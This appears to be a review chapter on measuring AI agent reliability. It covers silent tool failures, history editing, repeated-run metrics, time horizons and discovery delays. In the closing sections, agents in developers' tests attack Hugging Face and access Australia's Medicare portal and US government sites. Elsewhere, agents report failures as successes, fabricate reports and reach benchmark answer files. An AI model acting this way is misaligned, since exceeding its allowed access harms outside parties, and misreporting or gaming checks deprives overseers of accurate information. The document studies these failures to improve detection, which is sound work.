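The 170 cases can't be turned into a failure rate for agents, because Bai and colleagues chose tasks that would reveal more types of failure, and all the agents used one old model. The count also leaves out holes that neither the scanner nor the scoring rule flagged. Reviewer agents had approved many of the faulty programs, but the collection contains only faults that survived, so we can't tell how many others the reviewers stopped.

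### Faults planted in a tool

Researchers can study how agents respond to a misleading tool by planting a fault and varying what they tell the agent about it. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) studied APIs, the interfaces programs use to request data from one another. An API fails silently if it ignores part of a request but still reports success. Of 15 public research APIs, 11 did this for at least one plausible mistake in a request, and one returned a count 691 times too high.

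In the main experiment, agents had to count how many of a catalogue's 400 records met two or three conditions. The planted faults repeated on every call, so repeating a call gave the same wrong number. Without protection, seven open models gave a wrong count in 74.0% of these runs.

A single response doesn't show that an API has ignored a filter, but further queries can. Suppose a catalogue has 100 paper products, 30 of them in A4, and the API ignores the size when an agent asks for A4 paper, so it returns all 100. A program can then ask for paper that is not A4, and for all paper. A correct API would return 30 A4 products and 70 others, which add up to the total of 100. The faulty one returns 100 for every query, so its A4 and non-A4 counts add up to 200, twice the total it reports.

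Dip and colleagues' system, SilentGuard, runs this check automatically. The program that runs the agent's tool calls accepts only counts that pass and withholds any count that fails twice. The table shows the results of runs with a fault.

| Protection | Wrong | Correct | "Cannot be determined" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0% | 16.4% | 9.6% |
| Judge sees the check and advises the agent | 71.2% | 17.4% | 11.4% |
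| Agent gets a warning and may abstain | 18.2% | 5.0% | 76.8% |
| Judge sees the check and blocks the count | 6.1% | 3.5% | 90.4% |
| SilentGuard | 1.7% | 2.4% | 95.8% |

The advising judge flagged 82.4% of the faulty runs, but in 77.4% of the runs it flagged, the agent still reported the flagged count. The agents did respond to such signals. After a warning, their average stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning.

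A warning alone left 70.1% of answers wrong. Adding a short instruction that permitted the answer "cannot be determined" reduced this to 18.2%, so many agents had apparently assumed they had to give a number. With that instruction, the share of wrong answers ranged from zero for one model to 59% for another. A general caution without evidence of a fault made almost no difference, with 73.3% of answers wrong. The agents needed both evidence and permission to abstain, and only withholding the number worked for every model.

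SilentGuard can show that a count is impossible, but it usually has no other source for the true count, so it prevents wrong answers without supplying the right ones. It also withholds some correct numbers. For example, one planted fault makes the API ignore the word "not", which breaks the check but leaves an ordinary count correct. Correct answers therefore fell by 14 percentage points, while wrong ones fell by 72. If a correct answer is worth €1 and giving no answer is worth €0, this trade pays off when a wrong answer costs more than about €0.19. On tasks without a fault, accuracy was 84.9% with or without SilentGuard.

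An agent can recover if the check identifies a mistake the agent can fix. In a test on nine real APIs, the researchers changed one filter name in the documentation. SilentGuard compared each request with the API's published list of parameters and rejected the misnamed filter. Correct answers rose from 3.5% to 69.5% because the agent received an error message instead of a plausible number.

The 1.7% applies only to faults that the check can detect. On six types of fault written after the method was final, wrong answers fell from 61.1% to 24.5%. The remaining errors came from faults that keep the sums consistent. For instance, if an API wrongly treats "printer" and "printing" as the same word, the counts with and without the condition can still add up.

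Newer models also needed protection. GPT-5.6 Sol gave a wrong count in 89.4% of faulty runs, more than the average open model. A warning reduced this to 11.3% but lowered accuracy on fault-free tasks from 98.6% to 77.8%. The warning barely helped GPT-5.6 Terra and didn't help GPT-5.6 Luna. With SilentGuard, each of the three models gave a wrong count in at most 1.4% of faulty runs. The researchers ran these tests on an internal platform at Genentech, where they worked, and company policy prevents them from releasing the logs.

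### Histories that hide an uncorrected error

Programs often shorten or tidy the history of a long run before the agent continues. Removing an error from the history doesn't remove it from the database. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested the effect of such changes by freezing runs partway through, editing the history and letting a model continue.

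In the first experiment, an agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly meal plan, and uses tools to find the correct value for each square. The researchers collected 319 moments at which an agent had just entered a wrong value. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continued from each moment with four versions of the history but the same grid. The researchers measured the share of the next two or three unfinished squares that ended up correct.

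| Version of the history | Squares correct |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 50.1% |
| Error left in place, with an empty note added | 50.6% |
| Error left in place, with a note giving the correct value | 65.8% |
| Rewritten as if the agent had entered the correct value | 43.7% |

The last two versions contain the same correct value, but the truthful note helped and the rewritten history did harm. A likely reason is that the rewritten history marks the square as finished, so the model doesn't return to it. This can't fully explain the harm, because about two-thirds of the loss occurred on other squares. Most of the note's benefit was at the square it named, and the correct value is often unavailable in a real system. The two versions also differ in more than truthfulness, because the note appears as a message from the user and the rewritten entry appears as the agent's own action.

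The second experiment used 65 AppWorld tasks, frozen just after the agent had changed a database. The researchers either kept the change or undid it. Independently of that choice, they showed the model either the original success message or an error message saying that no data had changed. The table gives the share of tasks that the two models then completed in full.

| State of the database | Success message | Error message |
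|---|---|---|
| Change missing | 28% | 45% |
| Change present | 49% | 38% |

The models did better with the true message in both states, so a success message helped when the action had changed the database and hurt when it had not. This pattern was statistically clear for six of the eight models at the stricter level the researchers had set in advance. False error messages also led to duplicates. In tasks where the original action had added a row to the database, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51% of runs after a false error message, compared with 4% after a true success message. However, the error message also stated that no data had changed, which may have encouraged the model to repeat the action.

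### What records and planted faults can each establish

Records show that agents report failures as successes even when unprovoked, and how often they do so on a given set of tasks, but seldom why. The telecom customers may have caused the low rate there, but more counts from the same runs will not settle it. Researchers can answer such questions by planting faults, because they can then change one thing and keep the rest the same. Dip and colleagues used this method to separate the effect of a warning from the effect of permission to abstain.

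But the researcher also decides how often a planted fault occurs. The 74.0% rate of wrong answers comes from runs that all had a fault. If one run in 100 had such a fault, these faults would cause wrong answers in 0.74% of all runs without SilentGuard and 0.02% with it. The survey of 15 APIs shows that these faults exist, but not how often agents trigger them. With correct documentation, unprotected agents answered 92.1% of the questions about the real APIs correctly.

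Pakhomov and colleagues found that mismatches between the tool's confirmations and the true state arise without intervention in the grid task. Agents declared 1,074 of 1,350 ordinary runs complete, and 393 of those contained a wrong value that the tool had confirmed as set. In AppWorld, all 72 successful writes that they checked had taken effect, so they had to create the mismatch themselves. The harm they measured in AppWorld is real, but false success messages may be rare there.

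Researchers can also use records to decide what to change and then test the change. In *Aegis*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) located the first failed step in each of 142 failed runs by older models. They then altered the test environments, for example by stating changes of state explicitly and having code check the rules. Success rates on tasks they had not analysed rose by 6.7% to 12.5% on average. Because they made several changes together, the gain can't be credited to better visibility alone.

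In nearly all of these studies, a program or a person inspected the result soon after the run ended. The studies can therefore measure how many failures an agent didn't report, but not how long those failures would have lasted in a company where nobody was checking.

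## Repeated tests: measuring how reliable an agent is

A test that runs each task once gives only an average success rate. It doesn't show whether an agent always fails the same tasks, like the warehouse agent that failed only on public holidays, or fails unpredictably.

Two measures separate them. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If every run succeeds independently with probability p,

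pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ.

If an agent has a 90% chance of succeeding on each independent run of every task, then over five runs its pass@5 (the chance that at least one run succeeds) is 99.999% and its pass^5 (the chance that all five succeed) is 59%. If the agent instead always fails the same tenth of its tasks and always passes the rest, both measures are 90% for any number of runs.

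A high pass@k is useful only if someone can pick out the successful run. A programmer can test five drafts of a program and keep the one that works, but a purchasing agent that tried five times would have sent five orders before the first stock count arrived. Pass^k is therefore the relevant measure for this kind of work.

Raising an agent's observed success rate to the power k tends to overestimate pass^k when there are only a few runs. If an agent succeeds in four runs out of five, this method estimates pass^2 as 0.8², or 64%. The five runs contain ten possible pairs, and both runs succeeded in six of them, so the unbiased estimate is 60%.

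*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, September 2026), a review, recommends a stricter version, in which a run counts as a success only if it leaves the correct lasting state and has no side effects elsewhere. This can change the result a great deal. In the study of rule violations by Cao and colleagues, GPT-5 completed 79% of retail tasks but only 58% without a violation. If every task were equally hard, the probability of five successes in a row would be 31% if violations were ignored and 7% if they counted as failures.

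### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into twelve measures, each on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

| Group | Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Success or failure in repeated runs of a task |
| Consistency | Action types | How often each type of action occurs in different runs |
| Consistency | Action order | The sequence of actions in different runs |
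| Consistency | Resources | Cost, time and number of calls in different runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with and without injected tool errors |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy with and without changed data formats and parameter names |
| Robustness | Prompt | Accuracy with original and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | Stated confidence and actual success rate |
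| Predictability | Discrimination | Confidence on successes and on failures |
| Predictability | Brier score | Each stated confidence and its outcome |
| Safety | Compliance | Tasks with and without a rule violation |
| Safety | Harm | The severity of the violations |

For outcome consistency, let p̂ be the share of successful runs on one task. The score is the average over all tasks of

(2p̂ − 1)².

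Suppose two agents attempt five tasks five times each, and both succeed in 20 of the 25 runs. The first succeeds four times out of five on every task, so its score is (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36. The second always completes four tasks and never the fifth, so its score is 1. An agent that failed every run would also score 1, because the score depends only on whether runs of the same task agree.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the researchers' public dashboard, explains that an earlier version of the formula overestimated the variation by a factor of K/(K − 1) for K runs. As a result, any task whose runs did not all agree scored zero, so four successes out of five counted the same as three out of five. The corrected formula gives 0.36 and 0.04 respectively.

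The corrected score is still somewhat too high when there are few runs. An agent that succeeds or fails at random with equal probability should score zero, but with five runs per task it will average 0.2, because some tasks will have four or five equal results by chance. The probability that two runs of the same task have different outcomes is more intuitive. With five runs per task, it is 0.625 × (1 − outcome consistency), so a score of 0.6 means that a quarter of all pairs of runs of the same task have different outcomes.

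The two measures of actions can differ widely. For example, an agent might read the count, place an order and then check the order in one run, but do the check first in another. Both runs use the same types of action, so the agent scores 1 on that measure. Its score for sequence is 0.33, because turning one sequence into the other takes two edits out of a possible three.

Fault robustness is accuracy with injected faults divided by accuracy without them, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9.

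After each task, the agent is asked how confident it is that it succeeded, and the measures of predictability use its answer.

| Stated confidence | Tasks | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 3 |
| 50% | 5 | 2 |

Calibration is 1 minus the average gap between confidence and success rate. The gaps are 30 and 10 percentage points, so the score is 1 − 0.20 = 0.80. Discrimination is the AUROC of the stated confidence, here 0.60. The Brier measure is 1 minus the Brier score, the average squared error:

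1 − (3 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81 + 5 × 0.25)/10 = 0.71.

An agent that gave a confidence of 50% for all ten tasks would have perfect calibration and a Brier measure of 0.75, both better than this agent's. But its confidence scores would not help the owner decide which tasks to check, so calibration has to be read together with discrimination.

The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier measure. Rabanser and colleagues leave out safety because an average could hide the harm done by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster in the remaining 1%.

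### What fifteen models scored

The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used the 165 general-assistant tasks in GAIA's validation set and 26 of the 50 airline tasks in tau-bench, leaving out the 24 in which an earlier audit had found errors. Each model attempted each task five times. In further tests, the team reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data or injected faults into 20% of tool calls.

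They conclude that two years of model releases brought only small gains in reliability, moderate on tau-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Calibration improved noticeably. Discrimination improved on tau-bench but not on GAIA, and outcome consistency remained weak. Agents tended to choose the same types of action in every run but in a different order.

The newest models on the dashboard are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so it has no results for GPT-6 Astra or its contemporaries. The scores for GPT-5.5 and its predecessor, GPT-5.2, illustrate the general pattern. They come from Princeton's pages *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, and from the GAIA results on its *Benchmark* and *Agent* pages.

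| Measure | GPT-5.2, tau-bench | GPT-5.5, tau-bench | GPT-5.5, GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% | 62.8% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Calibration | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Discrimination | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Brier measure | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Fault robustness | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Overall reliability | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.79 |

On tau-bench, accuracy rose by 19 points while outcome consistency changed by only 0.03. That change is too small to interpret with only 26 tasks, because a single task going from four successes in five runs to five in five would raise the consistency score by 0.025. On GAIA, two runs of GPT-5.5 on the same task gave different outcomes about 25% of the time.

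About half of the rise in the Brier measure could come from higher accuracy alone rather than better self-knowledge. An agent that always states its average success rate a as its confidence scores 1 − a(1 − a), which is 0.76 at GPT-5.2's accuracy and 0.84 at GPT-5.5's. GPT-5.2 did worse than this simple forecast, and GPT-5.5 did about as well. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 scored 0.80, slightly better than the simple forecast's 0.77.

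An accurate agent can still have poor discrimination. The most accurate agent on GAIA completed 79.2% of the tasks but scored only 0.57 for discrimination, little better than guessing, while an agent that completed 25.7% scored 0.76. The first agent's stated confidence would be almost no help to an owner who wanted to find its riskiest tasks and review them by hand.

The claim that reliability lags behind accuracy depends partly on how each is scaled. On the dashboard's averages over both benchmarks, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%, and overall reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87. This narrow range doesn't show that the weakest agent is nearly as dependable as the best. On GAIA, the least accurate agent completed 12.9% of the tasks but tied for the highest outcome consistency, 0.84, because it failed so regularly. Smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and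 colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task, but some small models may simply fail the same tasks every time.

Faults in the test program can have the same effect. Princeton reports that a missing software component made the agent fail every GAIA task that used a certain type of spreadsheet. Such a fault lowers accuracy but raises outcome consistency. The researchers fixed the missing component and also closed three routes to GAIA's answers. The agent could reach a file that contained the answers, could recognise the benchmark from its folder names, and sometimes went straight to a website with a copy of them.

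The safety results come from an even smaller sample. A GPT-4o judge checked the records for violations such as incorrect refunds or skipped identity checks. The newest models had the fewest violations, and incorrect charges and refunds were the most common type. Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity. But GPT-5.5's harm score on tau-bench was 0.40, which implies an average severity of 0.60 on a scale where a medium violation counts as 0.50 and a high one as 1. Only about 6% of its tasks had a violation, so a few serious cases could account for the high average.

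All these scores may be somewhat too favourable, because the researchers turned off random word choice where the model allowed it, which removes a source of variation that many real agents have. They also used only one agent program per benchmark, and a different program could produce a different profile.

### Faults that the agent can see

Almost all the agents scored close to 1 for fault robustness, including 14 of the 15 on GAIA. Given the details of the test, these scores support a much weaker conclusion than that the agents cope well with broken tools.

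First, few of the faults reached the agents. The fault program selected 20% of calls but retried each of them up to three times, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. The chance that all three attempts failed was 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5%, so only about 2.1% of all calls returned a fault. In a task with 20 tool calls, the agent would have about a 35% chance of encountering at least one fault.

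Second, 90% of the injected faults were timeouts, server errors, rate limits or failed connections, all of which produce an explicit error. The other 10% were incomplete, malformed or empty responses. These are harder to recognise, but they affected only about one call in 500, and even an empty response is a sign that something went wrong.

The test included no late effects and no tool that reports success after doing the wrong thing. In the experiment by Dip and colleagues, tools returned plausible but false counts, and unprotected agents gave a wrong answer in 74% of runs. An agent could therefore get a perfect score for fault robustness on the dashboard and still accept almost any error that looks like a normal result. A better test would return a success message for an order that never reached the supplier, then reveal the missing delivery several steps later.

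### Whether capability will bring reliability

A natural objection to these measurements is that reliability will follow from capability, so developers need only work on accuracy. An agent that never fails is perfectly consistent, and it can truthfully state 100% confidence every time.

Rabanser and colleagues reply that the argument holds only at perfect accuracy, which current agents are far from reaching on realistic tasks. Two agents with the same imperfect accuracy can fail in very different ways. Rabanser and colleagues also expect agents to remain short of perfect accuracy, because researchers will keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve.

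The arithmetic partly supports both sides. If average accuracy is a, outcome consistency can't be below (2a − 1)². At 99% accuracy the minimum is 0.96, so an agent that accurate must be consistent. At 80% the minimum is only 0.36, and at 60% it is 0.04. Most agents on the dashboard are in the range where accuracy constrains consistency very little. On GAIA, for example, GPT-5.5's outcome consistency was 0.60, while another agent with an accuracy of 68.5% reached 0.84. Two runs of the same task had different outcomes about 25% of the time for GPT-5.5 and about 10% for the other agent.

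The reply about harder benchmarks is less convincing for an individual owner. A warehouse that orders paper every morning doesn't get a harder task each time the models improve. If accuracy on that task reaches 99.9%, the objection is right for that warehouse, even if agents remain erratic on the latest benchmark. But at 99% accuracy per order and five orders a week, about one week in 20 would contain a failure.

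The reliability an owner needs also depends on who acts on the result. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful to someone who reviews its suggestions, but unacceptable if it acts alone. Consistency is not always desirable either, since an agent that helps with brainstorming should not produce the same ideas every time.

### Time horizons at 50% and 80% success

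METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete, where length is the time skilled people need. It records this time for a collection of tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate. The 80% horizon is defined the same way and is always shorter.

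How much shorter depends on how the model fails. Suppose every minute of work carries the same risk λ of a fatal mistake. The chance of completing a task of length t is then e^(−λt), which gives

50% horizon = ln 2/λ = 0.693/λ and 80% horizon = −ln 0.8/λ = 0.223/λ.

If the failure rate λ were constant, the 80% horizon would be 0.32 of the 50% horizon, whatever the value of λ. For Claude Opus 4.5 on METR's original set of tasks, the 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, so a constant failure rate would imply an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes. The 80% horizon was actually 27 minutes, only 0.09 of the 50% horizon.

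The low ratio may reflect missing skills rather than erratic behaviour. If the model lacks a necessary skill for 16% of tasks, regardless of their length, and has a constant failure rate on the rest, the ratio is also 0.09. Such a model would fail the same short tasks every time, so its owner could learn to avoid them. METR's curve averages over different tasks of similar length, and only repeated runs of the same task can distinguish missing skills from chance failures.

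An owner who leaves an agent unattended would care more about horizons for higher success rates, but these are hard to estimate. A standard logistic curve through Opus 4.5's two horizons predicts 99% success only for tasks of about seven seconds, while the constant-failure model gives about four minutes. Both figures are extrapolations that depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve.

METR changed its set of tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), where Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was 320 minutes. Later models reached about 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) and at least 16 hours (an early version of Claude Mythos Preview). METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. When a model can complete most of the longest tasks, it fails too few of them to show where its success rate falls to 50%, so the result is only a lower bound. Estimates also depend on the statistical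 model, and a correction to METR's in March 2026 lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. METR also described its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June, as not robust.

### How late results weaken a clean record

An owner might set the benchmarks aside and count failures in the agent's own work. Suppose the agent has completed n tasks without one. A failure rate of p would produce such a record with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, which is approximately

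3/n.

After 300 tasks without a failure, an agent's failure rate could still be as high as 1%. Lowering that upper limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 tasks without a failure.

The outcomes of the tasks must be known. Suppose the purchasing agent, which places 40 orders a day and learns each result five days later, has had no known failures.

| Days of work | Orders placed | Results received | Bound if all orders count | Correct bound |
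|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 240 | 40 | 1.2% | 7.2% |
| 10 | 400 | 200 | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| 30 | 1,200 | 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.3% |

The delay matters most at the beginning, when the owner has to decide whether to trust the agent. It matters less later only because this agent produces many results a day. An agent that completes one 90-day project at a time would need more than seven years to produce 30 results, and even 30 successes would leave an upper bound of about 10% on its failure rate.

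The table also assumes that every failure shows within five days. If only a fraction f of failures come to light in that time, the bound becomes about

3/(n × f).

In the earlier example, the ordering tool reported an error for only one faulty order in ten. If the owner relied on those error messages, f would be 0.1. After 300 orders without an error, the failure rate could still be as high as 10%, the same as after 30 orders with complete checks. Unnoticed failures therefore weaken the record in the same way as late results. The owner can rarely measure f directly, but could estimate it by thoroughly checking a random sample of old orders.

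The 3/n rule requires independent outcomes, so related failures weaken it further. Five runs of each of 26 tasks make 130 runs, but they provide little information about a 27th task. Pan and colleagues show the effect with records from self-driving cars. Firms that test these cars in California report every disengagement, when a car leaves autonomous mode. At Waymo, disengagements per mile fell by about 2% a month between December 2017 and November 2019. Treating the events as independent gives a standard error of 1.1 percentage points, which makes a real improvement look probable. But the monthly counts varied about twice as much as independent events would. Allowing for that raises the standard error to 1.6 points, and the decline could easily be chance.

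Mileage was essential to this analysis because a firm with more disengagements may have driven further. For an agent, the equivalent could be hours of work or the number of tool calls. Pan and colleagues note that published accounts of AI failures rarely include how much the system was used, so readers can learn from them what types of failure occur but not how often. Pan and colleagues also warn against multiplying the failure rates of several agents built on the same model. If two agents each miss 10% of errors independently, only 1% of errors will get past both, but if they tend to miss the same errors, nearly 10% could.

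Pan and colleagues believe that reliability engineering offers a usable foundation for AI. They say a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and evidence from the exact system in use. Rabanser and colleagues are more cautious. They argue that the field still lacks precise definitions of failure and operating conditions for LLM agents, because an agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route and can receive requests that no one listed in advance. They offer their twelve measures as a practical substitute until the field agrees on better definitions. For a narrow job such as ordering paper, the agent's owner can probably define both now.

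Getting evidence that still applies is then likely to be the harder part. When the model, the prompt or a tool changes, results from the previous version may no longer apply, so the owner has to retest the affected parts. If an order's full results take 60 days to arrive and the owner installs a new model every month, every complete result will come from a version no longer in use.

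## Deployed agents: how long failures went unnoticed

In everyday use, no test program checks the result when an agent finishes, so a silent failure continues until somebody notices it. Measuring how long that takes requires a system that runs for months and operators who record what went wrong. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wei Wu, 2026) describes such a system, a personal assistant that Wu built and operates. It sends messages over WhatsApp and Discord and runs about 40 scheduled jobs, including several that use a language model to summarise notes and news. It has run on a single Mac since early March 2026. By June, it had 4,286 software tests and 827 further checks.

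### Twenty-two silent failures in eight weeks

Wu collected all 22 incidents between 9 April and 2 June that reached the live system, continued for a time while all automatic indicators showed normal operation, and later received a full written analysis. Each analysis gives the timeline, the trigger, the design flaw that spread the failure and what kept it hidden. Wu then sorted the incidents by how the error escaped notice.

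| Class | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirk of the computer or platform | 1 | A monitoring program stopped on unusual characters and stayed off for seven days |
| Wrong design assumption | 4 | A program looked for a file in the wrong places and worked without its filter for five days |
| Swallowed or diluted error | 5 | A daily digest failed twice, and the alert omitted the cause, a used-up quota |
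| Fabrication | 4 | A model announced a software release that had never happened |
| Skipped step or blind diagnosis | 8 | A finished job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule |

Fabrication is the class that Wu considers specific to language models. In one case, a nightly job was supposed to find common themes in about 290 notes:

1. A malformed character in a text from the web interrupted the program while it was writing a request to the model.
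2. The server rejected the incomplete request with an error message.
3. The program wrote that message to the channel it used for the model's answers, so the job saved "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON" as if it were a summary.
4. In the next stage, a model received the saved errors along with the instruction to find themes.
5. It wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", and the assistant delivered this to the user as a routine report. (Hugging Face is a website where developers share AI models and data.)

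The second model saw only the saved text, not the rejected request, so it was working under partial observability. A one-line change that sent error messages to a separate channel broke the chain. In another case, the fabrication came from a backup script, not a model. For weeks, when the model call behind a weekly review failed, the script sent leftover headings as the review and recorded that the model had worked.

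### Who noticed, and after how long

A person reading the assistant's messages caught roughly 70% of the failures, often because a report seemed shallow or had not arrived. Software tests caught almost none, largely because of how Wu chose the incidents, since a failure that a test had caught would not have been silent. Wu also had a language model review the previous day's messages. The model found real faults, including a fabrication and two bugs in its own program, but it also wrongly reported that a message had been cut off.

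Wu reports that failures went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days. In the 13-hour case, the agent saved notes under a filename that the system reserved for a special mode. In that mode, the system deleted the agent's replies before sending them, so users got no answer. In the 60-day case, a Mac's security settings blocked a backup. They also blocked the diagnostic tools, which returned empty results that looked normal.

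Both ends of this range are uncertain. The paper also describes a nine-hour outage, which is shorter than its stated minimum. It describes the backup failure as both a 60-day silence and a 60-day investigation. The operators tested six wrong explanations over several weeks, so part of the 60 days was probably spent on diagnosis, after somebody had noticed the problem.

Partway through the study, Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents to see how much the checks had helped. The checks in place before each incident would have fully caught none of the 15 and given a partial warning of two. Twelve involved a kind of problem that no check covered. The operators added new checks after each incident, and for 13 of the 15 (87%) they judged these at least half effective against a repeat.

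The zero is weak evidence because the selection rule nearly guarantees it. An incident that a daily check had caught beforehand would not have met the condition that all indicators looked normal. The 87% is the operators' rating of their own repairs, not a count of repeats prevented. One bug that they had fixed in a single place reappeared in eight other places two days later. No failure recurred after the operators wrote an automatic scan for its type, but the follow-up lasted only weeks. New forms of silent failure kept appearing at a roughly constant rate.

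Wu and an AI model, Claude, ran the system, classified its failures and wrote the paper, so no independent person has checked the classification. Others could check it, because the analyses and code are public. A record like this can establish that a kind of failure happens and show how it unfolded over days or weeks, which an hour-long benchmark run cannot. The percentages describe one assistant with an unusually attentive owner. In a company where nobody reads the daily digest, people would catch far fewer than 70% of such failures.

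### How long discovery and disclosure took

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. Companies and governments have since published enough dates to compare this incident with several others. For each incident, the table shows when the agents acted, when their developer found out, and when the affected party and the public learned of it.

| Developer and affected party | Agents acted | Developer found out | Affected party told | Public told |
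|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | 11 August | 10 September | 23 September |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July (two reached) | 30 July |
| OpenAI, US government websites | Summer | During a review after July | By late September | Late September |

Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* gives the dates of the Medicare portal access and the notification. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) dates the discovery to 11 August, while OpenAI's statement, reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), gives "mid-August". OpenAI therefore discovered the access about 54 days after it happened, and only because the attack on Hugging Face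 had led it to review earlier training and test runs.

OpenAI took another 30 days to tell Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. According to Infobae, OpenAI sent the notice to a general address for reporting security flaws, which staff check once a day. The agency informed the national cyber security centre five days later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and text messages also show delays inside the government.

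OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in October that the company now monitors its models in real time during tests. He said this had let it notify New South Wales of another improper access within 48 hours. Even if the 48 hours ran from the discovery rather than the access, the comparable figure for the Medicare portal was 30 days.

Hugging Face itself discovered the July attack. It announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data were affected. An earlier timeline in Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) puts this contact on 16 July. An alert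 on 19 July concerned other activity, inside OpenAI's own network. OpenAI recognised its agents' role on 20 July, when the two companies compared their findings.

OpenAI had received an earlier warning on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, when a monitoring tool reported unusual activity. Responders traced it to the same type of test, and the staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not recognise the significance of the agents' messages to one another. According to the report, some early signals could have led to a faster response. Wu's third class contains smaller examples of the same problem, in which a signal exists but doesn't reach anyone in a form that leads to action.

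The outside investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research can't establish why discovery took so long. OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period covers the attack, but not the June alert or the week before OpenAI made the connection.

Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and had found all three incidents by the next day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) puts the earliest in April, so at least 85 days passed before discovery. Neither Anthropic nor the partner that ran the tests knew that the test machines had internet access. Anthropic acknowledges that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem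 sooner. The two organisations it could reach had not noticed anything.

OpenAI's review also uncovered the activity on US government websites. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites* reports OpenAI's position that none of it amounted to a breach. The article gives no exact dates, so the delay for this row can't be calculated in days.

In the Medicare and Anthropic cases, the developers already had the evidence in their records, and most of the delay came before anyone searched them. A detector that needs fewer observations, the subject of the theory of detection delay, would have helped only if someone had run it on those records. The delays are also related, because all the searches followed the attack on Hugging Face. If Hugging Face had missed that attack, the other incidents might have stayed hidden much longer.

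All these agents were running in their developers' training or tests, some without the safeguards of the public products. Both companies say those safeguards would have flagged or blocked the behaviour. The agents reached real systems, but the delays in noticing their failures may not be typical of agents that customers use.

Some of the dates may still change. Hugging Face corrected its account of how long the attack lasted after publishing its reconstruction on 27 July, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. On 10 November the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the Medicare case but released neither the findings nor the full report, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), which cites the Guardian.

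### Failures missing from the record

An incident can enter these records only after somebody has discovered it, and this makes the observed delays too short. Suppose a company uses an agent for 90 days, and two silent failures begin every day. Staff notice one of them after 10 days and the other after 60, so the true average delay is 35 days. By day 90 they have found 80 failures of the first kind but only 30 of the second, because the rest of the slow ones are still running. The average in the record is

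(80 × 10 + 30 × 60) / 110 ≈ 23.6 days.

Slow failures also make up only 27% of the failures in the record, although they are half of all failures. If a third failure began every day and nobody ever noticed it, the record would be the same.

Wu recognises this problem and calls the delays right-censored, but statisticians would call them truncated, because failures still in progress are missing from the record. Censored data would include such a failure with a delay such as "60 days or more". The assistant had also been running for only about three months when data collection ended, so no failure in the study could have lasted longer.

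Selection may also make the average delay for all failures, including the obvious ones, look longer than it is. Wu left out crashes that were immediately obvious, and newspapers have more reason to report a three-month delay than a fault that someone fixed in an hour. The bias towards short delays applies to silent failures, which can do damage for months.

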